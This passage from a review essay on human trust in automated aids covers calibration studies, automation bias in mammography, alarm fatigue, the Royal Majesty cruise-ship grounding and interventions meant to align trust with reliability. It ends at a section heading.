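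Hussein and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more reliable swarm raises the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points and trust by 15 points. If, at a fixed level of reliability, each extra point of trust goes with one extra percentage point of acceptance, then 15 of the 20 points pass through trust. They found significant mediation when they compared each participant's behaviour across levels of reliability. They conclude that trust has predictive power and isn't just a by-product of the interaction.

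The analysis doesn't fully establish that trust caused participants to rely on the swarm. The researchers controlled the swarm's reliability but not the participants' trust, so something else that changes with reliability could affect both trust and acceptance. For example, participants might have learned how often the swarm was right and used this knowledge both to rate their trust and to decide which recommendations to accept. They might also have inferred their trust from how often they took the swarm's advice.

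High reliability also led participants to correctly accept more recommendations but correctly reject fewer. One would expect this if trust made them more willing to accept recommendations in general without helping them spot the bad ones. Accepting more may still have been sensible, since wrongly rejecting good advice becomes the bigger danger as bad advice becomes rare.

Drzakowski studied 253 undergraduates in a simulated airport security task where they could choose whether to use an automatic screener. Trust had significant positive effects on use of the screener and on monitoring it for errors. The effect on monitoring contrasts with the usual worry that people who trust automation will stop checking it.

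### Studies in which it doesn't

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no such link among 17 US Army aviators. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the aviators had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance fell below a threshold. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

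Before the trials, the aviators completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, or trait trust. After each trial, they rated their trust in this particular automation, or state trust, on the 12-item scale. Aviators with higher trait trust reported higher state trust, but neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on (all p > 0.48), whether they handed over a task unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt.

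The type of task predicted unprompted use much better. Aviators handed resource management to the automation in 59 of the 68 combinations of aviator and trial, tracking in 51, communications in 25 and system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators automated the first two tasks more often because those tasks need continuous attention or frequent adjustment.

With only 17 people, a correlation between a personal trait and behaviour has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The trust questionnaire also covered the automation as a whole, while the aviators used the automation very differently for different tasks. An aviator who trusted it to track a target but not to handle communications could show this in their behaviour but not in a single score. The aviators also used the automation about equally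 at both levels of reliability so, unlike in Hussein and colleagues' study, there was no detectable effect of reliability on reliance for trust to mediate.

The aviators may have had little reason to use the less reliable version less. Each additional 10% of automation use was associated with a score about one point higher. If handing over tasks helped at both levels of reliability, aviators should have done so whether their trust was low or high.

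Other studies had results between these two. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, trust correlated with acting on the aid's alarms among novices but not among certified screeners. In both groups, trust had no significant correlation with holding back when the aid gave no alarm. The certified screeners followed the aid more than the novices did, both when it gave an alarm and when it didn't, although the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. This comparison involved only 27 people, so finding a correlation in one group and not the other may be due to chance.

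*Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* describes an X-ray task in which people received advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many ignored both. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the aid more than the person shifted towards the aid during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance. Attitudes may matter most before people know their advisers well. Attitude and behaviour also differed in Holland and colleagues' study, where reliance changed slightly with the aid's reliability but trust stayed flat.

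Trust probably predicts reliance best when people judge one recommendation at a time and the aid's quality varies enough to change their minds. There is less reason to expect trust to predict reliance when they manage several tasks or when the aid is useful at every level of trust.

### Self-confidence and a 95% accurate aid

Appropriate reliance depends on how well the aid performs compared with the person, so self-confidence should matter as well as trust. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) tested this with face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Their 160 participants judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with help from a simulated facial recognition system. The system judged 38 of the 40 pairs correctly, and the researchers told participants it was 95% accurate.

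Participants' average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the system's help. If they had copied all its answers, they would have reached 95%, or about one and a half more correct pairs out of 40. Even the 130 people who said they trusted the system to help them fell short of its accuracy.

Before using the system, participants rated their trust in it and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10. The researchers subtracted self-confidence from trust to get relative trust, then correlated this with the share of the possible improvement each person achieved. Someone who went from 26 correct answers to 33, for example, gained half of the 14 available. Relative trust predicted this share better than either rating alone, as the rule would suggest. Its correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.18 for trust and −0.17 for self-confidence.

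However, this doesn't show that better-calibrated people used the system better. The system was more accurate than nearly all the participants, so almost anything that made them accept more of its answers would have helped. A participant who wrongly believed that it never made mistakes would have been right 95% of the time, more often than the average participant. The study supports higher trust in a very good aid. If the aid had been right 60% of the time, an equally strong correlation would probably have been negative.

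Self-confidence also correlated only weakly with unaided accuracy (0.09), so the people who felt entitled to overrule the system were not reliably the ones who were good at recognising faces. But overconfidence can't easily explain the average result. After working alone, participants estimated that they had been right about 64% of the time, when they had actually been right 82% of the time. They estimated the system's accuracy at 88%, so by their own figures most of them should have deferred to it.

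Before the aided half, 127 of the 160 participants predicted that their accuracy with the system's help would be below 95%. Carragher and colleagues suggest that they may have known they would disregard correct answers. One reason could be that confidence in a particular judgement differs from confidence in general. Someone who thinks they are bad at recognising faces may still feel certain that two photographs show different people. Overruling the system would be appropriate if this feeling were accurate, but apparently it often wasn't.

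People can also underestimate an aid after using it. In one experiment in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, participants estimated the proportion of malignant cells in simulated scans with help from an aid that was right 90% or 100% of the time. On average, they thought the aid was right 77% of the time. Better calibration would probably help people in this position if it changed their decisions as well as their estimates.

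### Comparing people with statistical ideals

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven models of how a person and an aid could reach a joint decision. The comparison helps to show how far people fall short and what they may be doing instead. The table shows five of these models applied to the face-matching study. The calculations assume that the participant is right 82.2% of the time, the system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and evenly divided between matching and non-matching faces.

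| Model | What the person does | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Chooses at random in a disagreement | 89% |
| Probability matching | Gives way in 95% of disagreements | 94% |
| Best decides | Always gives way to the more accurate party | 95% |
| Contingent criterion, used ideally | Demands strong evidence before contradicting the system | 96% |
| Optimal weighting | Weighs the system's evidence against their own | 97% |

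The participants' actual average, 91.3%, lies between the first two. They performed as though they gave way in about 71% of disagreements. (The real pattern was probably less random, because people are more likely to give way when they are unsure.)

In Bartlett and McCarley's own experiments, participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid that was 93% reliable. Their performance was closest to the two least efficient models and well short of the ideal. Showing them how strong the aid's evidence was, as well as its answer, made little difference, although this information could in principle have helped. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated this inefficient use with people looking for knives in X-ray images, also helped by a 93% reliable aid.

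Well-calibrated trust can still lead to poor decisions if people match probabilities, accepting an aid's labels only as often as the aid is right. Suppose there are two possible answers and an operator has no information except the aid's label. The operator knows that the aid is 80% reliable, so they accept 80% of its labels, chosen at random, and give the other answer for the rest. They are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but would be right 80% of the time if they accepted every label. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier studies in which people without access to the raw data matched probabilities in this way. Teaching people an aid's reliability may therefore achieve little if they don't also know how to use that figure.

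### Workload

Workload can change the best decision without any change in trust. Suppose the radar operator labels 85% of vessels correctly when there are few of them and 65% when the screen is crowded, while the aid labels 80% correctly in both cases. The operator should overrule the aid in quiet periods and follow it in busy ones. A researcher would then find that workload predicts reliance but trust doesn't, even though the operator is making the best decision in each period.

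Something like this may have happened in the Army experiment. When the aviators reported a higher workload, they were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation. Since the prompts appeared when performance was already getting worse, accepting the help was probably sensible. Similarly, *Understanding Is Key* describes research with the pasteurisation plant in which participants used even unreliable automation during faults, when they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

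Busy people may also accept help simply because they have no time to judge it. To distinguish this from sensible delegation, researchers would have to measure how well each person does the task alone at each level of workload. If people still accept help when the automation is worse at the task than they are, they are probably avoiding effort. Using automation did not reduce the workload the aviators reported, so they don't seem to have saved effort, if that was their aim. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have kept monitoring the automation after handing a task over.

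### Chiou and Lee's objection

In *Trusting Automation* (2023), Erin Chiou and John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review with See, argue that treating calibration as the main goal neglects the relationship between the person and the automation, and wider organisational results such as cooperation and resilience. They think designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the automation responds to people's goals and people can influence what it does. Goroza and colleagues say Chiou and Lee's model builds on earlier ones to account for how much more collaborative technology has become over two decades.

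The objection is strongest when the automation's capability depends on how people work with it. Suppose the vessel aid is right 80% of the time by itself but 88% of the time if the operator tells it about fishing fleets and closed shipping lanes. An operator who trusts it at 80 and never tells it anything is perfectly calibrated but gives up eight percentage points of accuracy. No measure of the gap between trust and reliability will show this loss, because calibration means matching trust to a given capability, and here the operator partly determines that capability.

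Chiou and Lee's argument matters less for the aids in most of these experiments. The face-matching participants couldn't teach the recognition system anything, and it couldn't flag a difficult pair for their help. They only had to decide whether to accept its answer. To do that well, they needed to know when the system was likely to be right, and a better relationship with it couldn't replace that knowledge.

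Responsive automation also makes it more important to check trust against performance. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that a good reputation or a humanlike appearance can raise trust without making a system more reliable. Responsiveness could do the same if an aid acknowledged everything the operator told it but kept making the same mistakes. The operator might be pleased with the relationship, and only a comparison with the aid's record would show that their trust was too high. Calibration is therefore still a good aim, but it should compare trust with capability in particular kinds of case and take account of how well the person would do without the aid.

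## What goes wrong when trust is miscalibrated?

In most laboratory experiments, a participant who trusts an aid too much or too little loses a few points, but at work the same mistake can wreck a ship or delay cancer treatment. Accident reports and clinical studies show some of this harm, though they are better evidence about behaviour than about trust. Accident investigators can't measure how much people trusted the aid before the accident, and clinical researchers often record people's decisions without asking about their trust.

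### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought it was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to the east. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

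The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after departure, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot could then no longer correct for wind and current, which pushed the ship slowly westwards for the next 33 hours.

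The receiver did signal the change, by chirping for one second and then displaying "SOL" and "DR" in small letters to indicate that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the installers had not connected it to an external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark. The electronic map at the console therefore looked normal and showed the ship on its route.

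The crew had several other ways to discover the error:

| Source of warning | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| Position alarm | It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Both now used the same heading and speed data, so they agreed. |
| Hourly positions on a paper chart | The officers copied them from the GPS receiver. |
| Depth alarm | The crew had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 metres. |
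| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | It gave the right position at the shoal, but the officers treated it as a backup. |
| Radar | The officer on watch had set it to a range of 6 miles. Nantucket would have appeared at 12. |

The chief officer testified to comparing GPS with Loran-C at 5 pm and 6 pm and finding the Loran-C position about a mile to the south-east. This is hard to reconcile with the ship's track, because by then the ship must have been more than ten miles west of its route. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

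At about 6.45 pm, the chief officer saw a radar target where the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes should have been. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles away and happened to appear at the expected time and bearing. Glare from the setting sun made it impossible to identify by eye. The chief officer told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy and that the buoy had appeared on radar, but did not mention that it had not been confirmed by eye, and the captain did not ask.

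The second officer took over at 8 pm. He never found the next buoy but told the captain he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. The ship grounded at 10.25 pm.

### Was it overtrust?

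The physical facts are fairly well established. Investigators found the separated cable, reproduced the receiver's behaviour in tests, and dated the failure using the records of a machine on the bridge that logged the ship's course and speed. All the watch officers testified that they had not noticed "SOL" or "DR" on the display, although they knew what the letters meant.

It is much less certain why they stopped checking. The NTSB writes that they "may have believed" a second source of position was unnecessary because GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. But the second officer had joined the ship only six weeks earlier, so any trust based on years of good performance must have come from colleagues or from other ships.

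The NTSB lists the officers' overreliance on automation as one of four probable causes of the grounding. The others are the company's failure to train the officers properly, faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Overtrust is one plausible explanation for the officers' overreliant behavior, but it is an attitude, and nobody measured it.

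The officers knew that GPS could fail. They were familiar with "chopping", when poor reception made the map jump about for a few minutes. Chopping usually set off the position alarm, so the officers had probably learned to expect an alarm whenever GPS went wrong. Their most damaging mistake may therefore have been to trust the alarm. The NTSB uses Wiener and Curry's term "primary/backup inversion" for this pattern, in which people come to depend on a backup warning and stop looking at the primary display. An officer could have estimated the reliability of GPS almost perfectly and still have made this mistake.

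### Why long success breeds overtrust

A long run without failures is weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose the radar operator's vessel aid has labelled 300 vessels without an error. If the aid's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

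(1 − p)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

The run therefore rules out only error rates above about 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly this limit.) An aid that mislabels one vessel in 200 would have a 22% chance of producing the same error-free record, and an operator who sees 100 vessels a day would see an error every two days on average. The operator would need about 3,000 trials without an error to rule out error rates above one in 1,000.

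Even this assumes that the operator notices every error. If they check only one label in ten, 300 vessels provide 30 observations, and the bound rises to 9.5%. If they check the first 50 labels and then stop, the bound stays at 5.8% however long they keep using the aid.

An operator who has stopped checking may still count every uneventful label as a success. After 300 apparent successes, the operator who learns by counting and starts with α = 7.5 and β = 2.5 would estimate the aid's reliability at 99%, although the 50 labels they checked justify an estimate of only 96%. As trust grows, operators check less and so miss errors that would have lowered it. For more than a day after the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty lost the satellite signal, the ship's officers copied a position from it every hour, and each position seemed to confirm that the ship was on course.

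A system's good record can also come from conditions that have since changed. Four months before the accident, the cruise line had moved the GPS antenna to reduce chopping. The crew then complained much less, so GPS probably seemed more dependable than ever. But the cable now ran exposed across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it. The investigators could not establish what had pulled it loose. The years of reliable service before the move were poor evidence of how reliable the new cable would be.

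Checking a reliable system less often can be sensible, as Moray argued about monitoring in general, but this defence is weak when checks take little time. Suppose that comparing GPS with Loran-C takes a dollar's worth of an officer's time and that a grounding costs $7 million. If the comparison would prevent the grounding, it is worth making whenever the chance of an unnoticed failure is above one in seven million. Three years without a serious problem can't show that the chance is anywhere near that low.

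The autopilot's makers had foreseen the problem. Their manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that worked faultlessly.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers distinguish two ways overtrust can lead to errors. Complacency is monitoring automation too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. People can't disregard information in this sense if they never looked at it, so the difference depends partly on whether they saw the contradictory information and gave it too little weight.

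The grounding seems to involve both complacency and automation bias. The officers failed to look at the letters on the GPS receiver, which fits complacency. The second officer heard about the red lights and the discoloured water but went on trusting the map, which fits automation bias. Both terms describe only the behaviour, which could be caused by high trust, poor training or a badly placed display.

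Distinguishing complacency from automation bias matters because researchers need different evidence to study each. For complacency, they have to know how often people check the automation and how often they should. For automation bias, they can give people wrong advice alongside the evidence against it and see which people follow.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system for describing findings in breast images. They saw a suggested category for each one, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

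| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

(The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by the Radiological Society of North America.)

The three groups of readers did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience mainly helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced readers then got more than half of the images wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put an image in too high a category.

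These figures compare readers' accuracy on images with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone. Suppose a reader would get 60% of the images right without help. Correct suggestions then raise this to 80% and wrong ones lower it to 20%, so wrong suggestions account for 40 points of the 60-point gap and correct ones for the other 20.

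The inexperienced readers were also bad at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They agreed with about 80% of the correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they rated 20% of the images correctly, so they followed at most 80% of the wrong suggestions. The true figure may be close to 80%, in which case they had almost no resolution between good and bad advice. The very experienced readers followed 82% of the correct suggestions and at most 55% of the wrong ones.

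If the rates in the table hold for the last 40 images, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time. They would have been right 70% of the time by copying every suggestion. They therefore overruled good advice too often as well as accepting bad advice, so overtrust alone doesn't describe their errors well.

The 10 correct suggestions at the start stand in for a longer failure-free run. Ten trials without an error rule out only error rates above 26%. But an aid that is wrong 30% of the time, as this one was in the second set, would start with 10 correct suggestions in only about 3% of cases, so even a careful radiologist would have had good reason to expect a lower error rate. Because all the radiologists had the same kind of start, with no comparison group that saw errors from the beginning, the experiment can't show that the early success caused the later mistakes.

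Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can follow bad advice, but weak evidence about how often they do so at work.

### Cancers that a real AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions and scored each from 0 to 100. The screen showed only marks that scored at least 10. The researchers tracked the readers' eye movements and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

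The AI missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader had found 71% of these without AI but found only 39% with it, despite seeing the same images both times. The readers apparently took the lack of a convincing mark as evidence that a breast was healthy, much as the officers of the Royal Majesty took the silence of the position alarm as evidence that GPS was working.

Wrong marks had the opposite effect. On 14 cases without cancer where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report on the study, describes a healthy patient whose images had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. If so, readers took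 weak marks, like missing ones, as a reason not to worry, which helped them clear healthy patients but harmed their reading of cancers the AI had left unmarked.

The eye-tracking results give some indication of whether the readers were complacent. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.47 times per second without AI and 0.44 times with it, a fall of about 6%, while the share of cancers they found fell by almost half. Looking slightly less seems unlikely to explain a loss of that size, so the readers probably also judged what they saw differently. But an average rate doesn't show whether they looked in the right place, and a reader could miss a tumour by skipping a single region.

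Every reader worked first without AI and then with it, so the order could have affected the results. But any memory of the cases should have helped them in the second round, which makes the drop in detection more striking. Taib and colleagues, like Dratsch and colleagues, showed readers far more AI errors than they would meet in ordinary screening.

Radiologists with an aid can miss cancers they would have found alone and still find more in total, so none of this implies that they should avoid such aids. Sánchez also reviews a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women, in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two readers per image.

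Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general habit of deferring to advice when one is unsure. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice from a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases.

Inexperience seems to make the problem worse, but the most dramatic evidence for this is thin. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged from case notes whether children had autism, sometimes with an AI tool that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a decision. When the tool was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. The study's percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The clinicians' confidence was high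 whether or not the tool was correct, which is perhaps more worrying, because confident people have little reason to recheck their decisions.

### Capable aids that people override

Undertrust rarely produces a single disaster that people can investigate. It tends to result in delays, extra work and help that people turn down, so overtrust probably looks like the bigger problem in published accident records.

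One example from ordinary work is that of British railway signallers, who supervise Automatic Route Setting (ARS). This system sets the tracks for trains according to the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does. For *Understanding Is Key*, researchers observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS, for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds.

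On average, the signallers spent 9% of the time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1% to 19%. One chose not to use ARS at all. Traffic can't explain all of this variation, because people on the same workstation at the same time of day also differed widely. The eight signallers who intervened least, relative to others on their workstation, agreed more with the statement "I trust ARS" than the five who intervened most, and said they understood better how it worked.

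The study classifies these interventions as disuse. Some may have been, but a signaller who spots a bad decision coming and prevents it is using the system well. The study did not measure whether the interventions reduced delays, so it can't distinguish undertrust from skill. It is also unclear whether signallers intervene because they don't trust or understand ARS, or fail to understand it because they keep stepping in before it acts.

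If the second explanation is right, undertrust can sustain itself, just as overtrust can when people miss the automation's failures. Because ARS doesn't show in advance which route it will set, a signaller who always sets the route first never learns whether ARS would have made the same choice. That signaller's trust couldn't grow even if the system were perfect.

Physicians gained little from a capable diagnostic aid in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, an older language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Physicians with access could have gained up to 16 points more if they had known when to defer to it.

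The trial shows a large gap between what the model could do and what physicians achieved with it, but not how much of the gap was due to trust. Undertrust is a plausible explanation, since physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They may also have asked the model poor questions and received worse answers than the researchers did. The trial did not measure which of these happened, and with so few participants it could have missed a benefit of several points.

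### Alarms after false alarms

People who have heard many false alarms often respond more slowly to the next alarm, or not at all. This "cry wolf" effect is a form of undertrust when the alarms are still worth answering, which depends on more than how often they are correct.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Sánchez reports that in a test with data from 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of the model's alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. These figures imply that around 7% of patients had sepsis. An alert raised the probability of sepsis to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to about 5%.

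A nurse who doubts such a sepsis alert is well calibrated, since there are about seven false alerts for every true one. Checking the patient is still worthwhile if missing a case of sepsis does more than about seven times as much harm as an unnecessary check. In that case, a nurse who ignores the alerts has an accurate opinion of the model but makes the wrong decision.

Ignoring only some alerts is hardly better if staff can't tell which are true. If they match their response rate to the alerts' accuracy and answer 12 of every 100, chosen more or less at random, they would reach only one or two of the 12 patients who have sepsis. The test evaluated the model, not the staff, so it does not show how many alerts people ignored.

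False alarms can also do harm by leading people to turn an alarm down or off. The Royal Majesty's depth alarm was normally set to 0 metres in port because it would otherwise have sounded continuously. This was sensible in the harbour, but nobody changed the setting at sea. If the alarm had been set to 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the ship ran aground.

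A similar problem may have affected the letters on the GPS receiver. "SOL" and "DR" had appeared during every episode of chopping, and these episodes usually ended on their own within minutes. The NTSB suggests that the officers had perhaps learned to pay the letters little attention. If so, too little trust in one warning and too much in another contributed to the same accident. This is also an inference. The officers testified that they had not seen the letters on this voyage, and the receiver's position in the chart room could be enough to explain that.

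### Distrust that spreads

A fault in one part of a system can make people distrust parts that work well, as the bad pump display did in Muir and Moray's research. The harm depends on what people stop using as a result. Suppose the vessel aid gets 99% of positions and 80% of labels right, while the operator, working by hand, would get 90% of positions and 80% of labels right. If the operator switches off the whole aid after a run of bad labels, labelling accuracy stays the same on average, but nine more positions in every hundred are wrong. A study that measured only labelling accuracy would miss this loss.

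When one component fails, operators should also be more wary of others that can fail for the same reason. If a dirty sensor causes a bad label and also supplies the tracker, the operator is right to doubt the tracked positions too, but a fault in the labelling software is no reason to doubt the tracker. People may find this hard to judge from the screen, because a single display can combine data from independent sources, and separate instruments can share a source.

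On the Royal Majesty, the map, the position alarm and the hourly marks on the paper chart all relied on the same GPS receiver, though they looked like three separate confirmations of the ship's position. An officer who noticed "DR" (dead reckoning) on the receiver and knew how the bridge was wired would have had reason to doubt all three, but not Loran-C, the depth sounder or the lookouts.

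## Which interventions bring trust closer to reliability?

Designers and trainers can try to prevent these errors by changing what people know about an aid or what they see while using it. The best intervention should depend on the type of error. Raising or lowering all of a person's trust ratings by the same amount can correct a constant error, but an operator who trusts good and bad versions of the vessel aid equally, or good and bad labels equally, needs better trust resolution.

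Poor resolution seems fairly common. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications and found that people generally trusted more reliable systems more. In some studies, though, people trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. They noticed the difference in reliability but adjusted their trust too little, so their slopes were below 1.

### Four dimensions

Wischnewski and colleagues started from more than 1,000 papers and kept only experiments that compared people's trust with what a system could do. They excluded studies that showed only that an intervention, such as an explanation, raised trust, because higher trust may be misplaced. They sorted the remaining interventions along four dimensions.

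| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before or after use, such as a briefing | During use, such as a confidence score with each label |
| Warrant | Information about what the system can do | Reputation or a humanlike appearance |
| Adaptation | The same for every user | Only when a user seems to trust too much or too little |
| Content | How well the system performs | How the system reaches its answers |

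The table suggests what each intervention could achieve but doesn't show which ones work. A briefing that gives only the vessel aid's overall reliability can correct the level of trust but can't help the operator spot a bad label. A confidence score with each label could help with that. An explanation of how the aid works might do both, but the operator has to figure out what it implies about performance, and some operators will be better at this than others.

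Apologies show why resolution matters as well as the level of trust. Several studies in the review tested whether a system could repair trust after a failure by apologising, explaining itself or promising to do better, and their results conflict. In one study, apologising worked better than denying the error. In another, promises and explanations worked better than apologies, and two more found that apologies had no effect. Another found that repair attempts made a system seem more benevolent and honest but generally no more capable. At best, an apology restores the level of trust. It can't improve resolution unless it also gives the operator information about the next label, and if the failure showed that the aid is bad, restoring trust makes calibration worse.

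### What the measures can show

Most of the studies tested calibration by checking whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this a serious weakness. If people rated their trust in a 60% reliable aid at 85 and in a 90% reliable aid at 90, they would pass the test despite trusting the less reliable aid 25 points too much (assuming trust and reliability can be compared on the same scale). An intervention that widened the gap between the ratings from 5 points to 10 would seem to improve calibration, even if it did so by raising trust in the better aid to 95.

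Another 18 papers measured how far people's reliance departed from the ideal. In one, participants could check images for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate the job to an aid, and the researchers calculated from the aid's reliability how many images people should delegate. This method can show whether people rely on an aid too much or too little, but people may also delegate because they want less work.

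These differences make it hard to interpret the mixed results. For example, one study found that feedback on performance did not affect calibration, while others found that it helped. (Feedback after every trial also did not make trust follow reliability in Holland and Neyedli's experiment.) The studies may disagree because feedback works only in some tasks, or because they measured different things. The review found no field studies, and few of the experiments recruited experts.

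### Explaining a malfunction in advance

Two driving-simulator experiments tested how failures affect trust, and whether advance information changes that effect. Participants sat in an automated car on a motorway and played a game on a tablet. After each automated overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7 on a shortened version of the 12-item questionnaire.

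In the first experiment, with 31 people, the car malfunctioned halfway through the drive for about half the participants. It gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the second, with 47 people, the researchers also varied what participants knew. Half learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. The other half learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. This second group also got a detailed description of the safe mode and experienced a malfunction during practice.

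| Experiment and group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One overtake later | Last overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| 2, malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| 2, malfunction, full information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| 2, no malfunction, full information | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

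(The groups without a malfunction gave their ratings at the same points in the drive. The table leaves out the other ratings from both experiments. It also leaves out the second experiment's group with neither a malfunction nor full information, whose trust rose slowly from 5.98 to 6.22 over the same part of the drive.)

Trust fell by about half a point after an unexplained malfunction and recovered by the next rating. Among informed drivers, it fell by only 0.08 points after a malfunction, less than the 0.12 among informed drivers who had no malfunction. The researchers think a longer questionnaire at that point may explain why trust fell without a malfunction.

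The evidence that information caused the difference between the groups is weaker than these averages suggest. The researchers tested for a dip in each group separately and found a significant one only among the uninformed drivers. They did not test whether the two dips differed, and the groups had only 11 and 12 people.

The experiments show that the level of trust changed after a failure, but they also don't show that it came closer to the car's reliability, because the researchers never compared the two. The informed drivers' steady trust may have been reasonable, since they learned little from a failure they already expected. But the information they were given would be harmful if it led people to explain away failures that showed the car was worse than they thought. It also didn't significantly lower trust at the outset. After practice, informed drivers rated their trust at 5.19 and uninformed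 drivers at 5.33.

The warning about white surfaces could have improved resolution, since it gave drivers a reason to trust the car less next to a white truck than on an empty road, but we can't tell from the ratings whether it did. In another driving study, described by Wischnewski and colleagues, knowing an automated vehicle's capabilities and limitations raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one. Since trust rose for both, accidents probably fell because drivers knew when to be careful.

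The first experiment also included take-over requests, in which the car reached its limits and prompted the driver to steer. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. It fell again after the second, near the end of the session, and had not recovered by the last rating. Among drivers who had no malfunction, it dropped from 5.72 to 5.12 after the second request and was 5.02 at the last rating. Because only one more rating followed the fall, it's unclear whether repeated requests do lasting damage to trust or recovery just takes longer.

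### Warning people about errors

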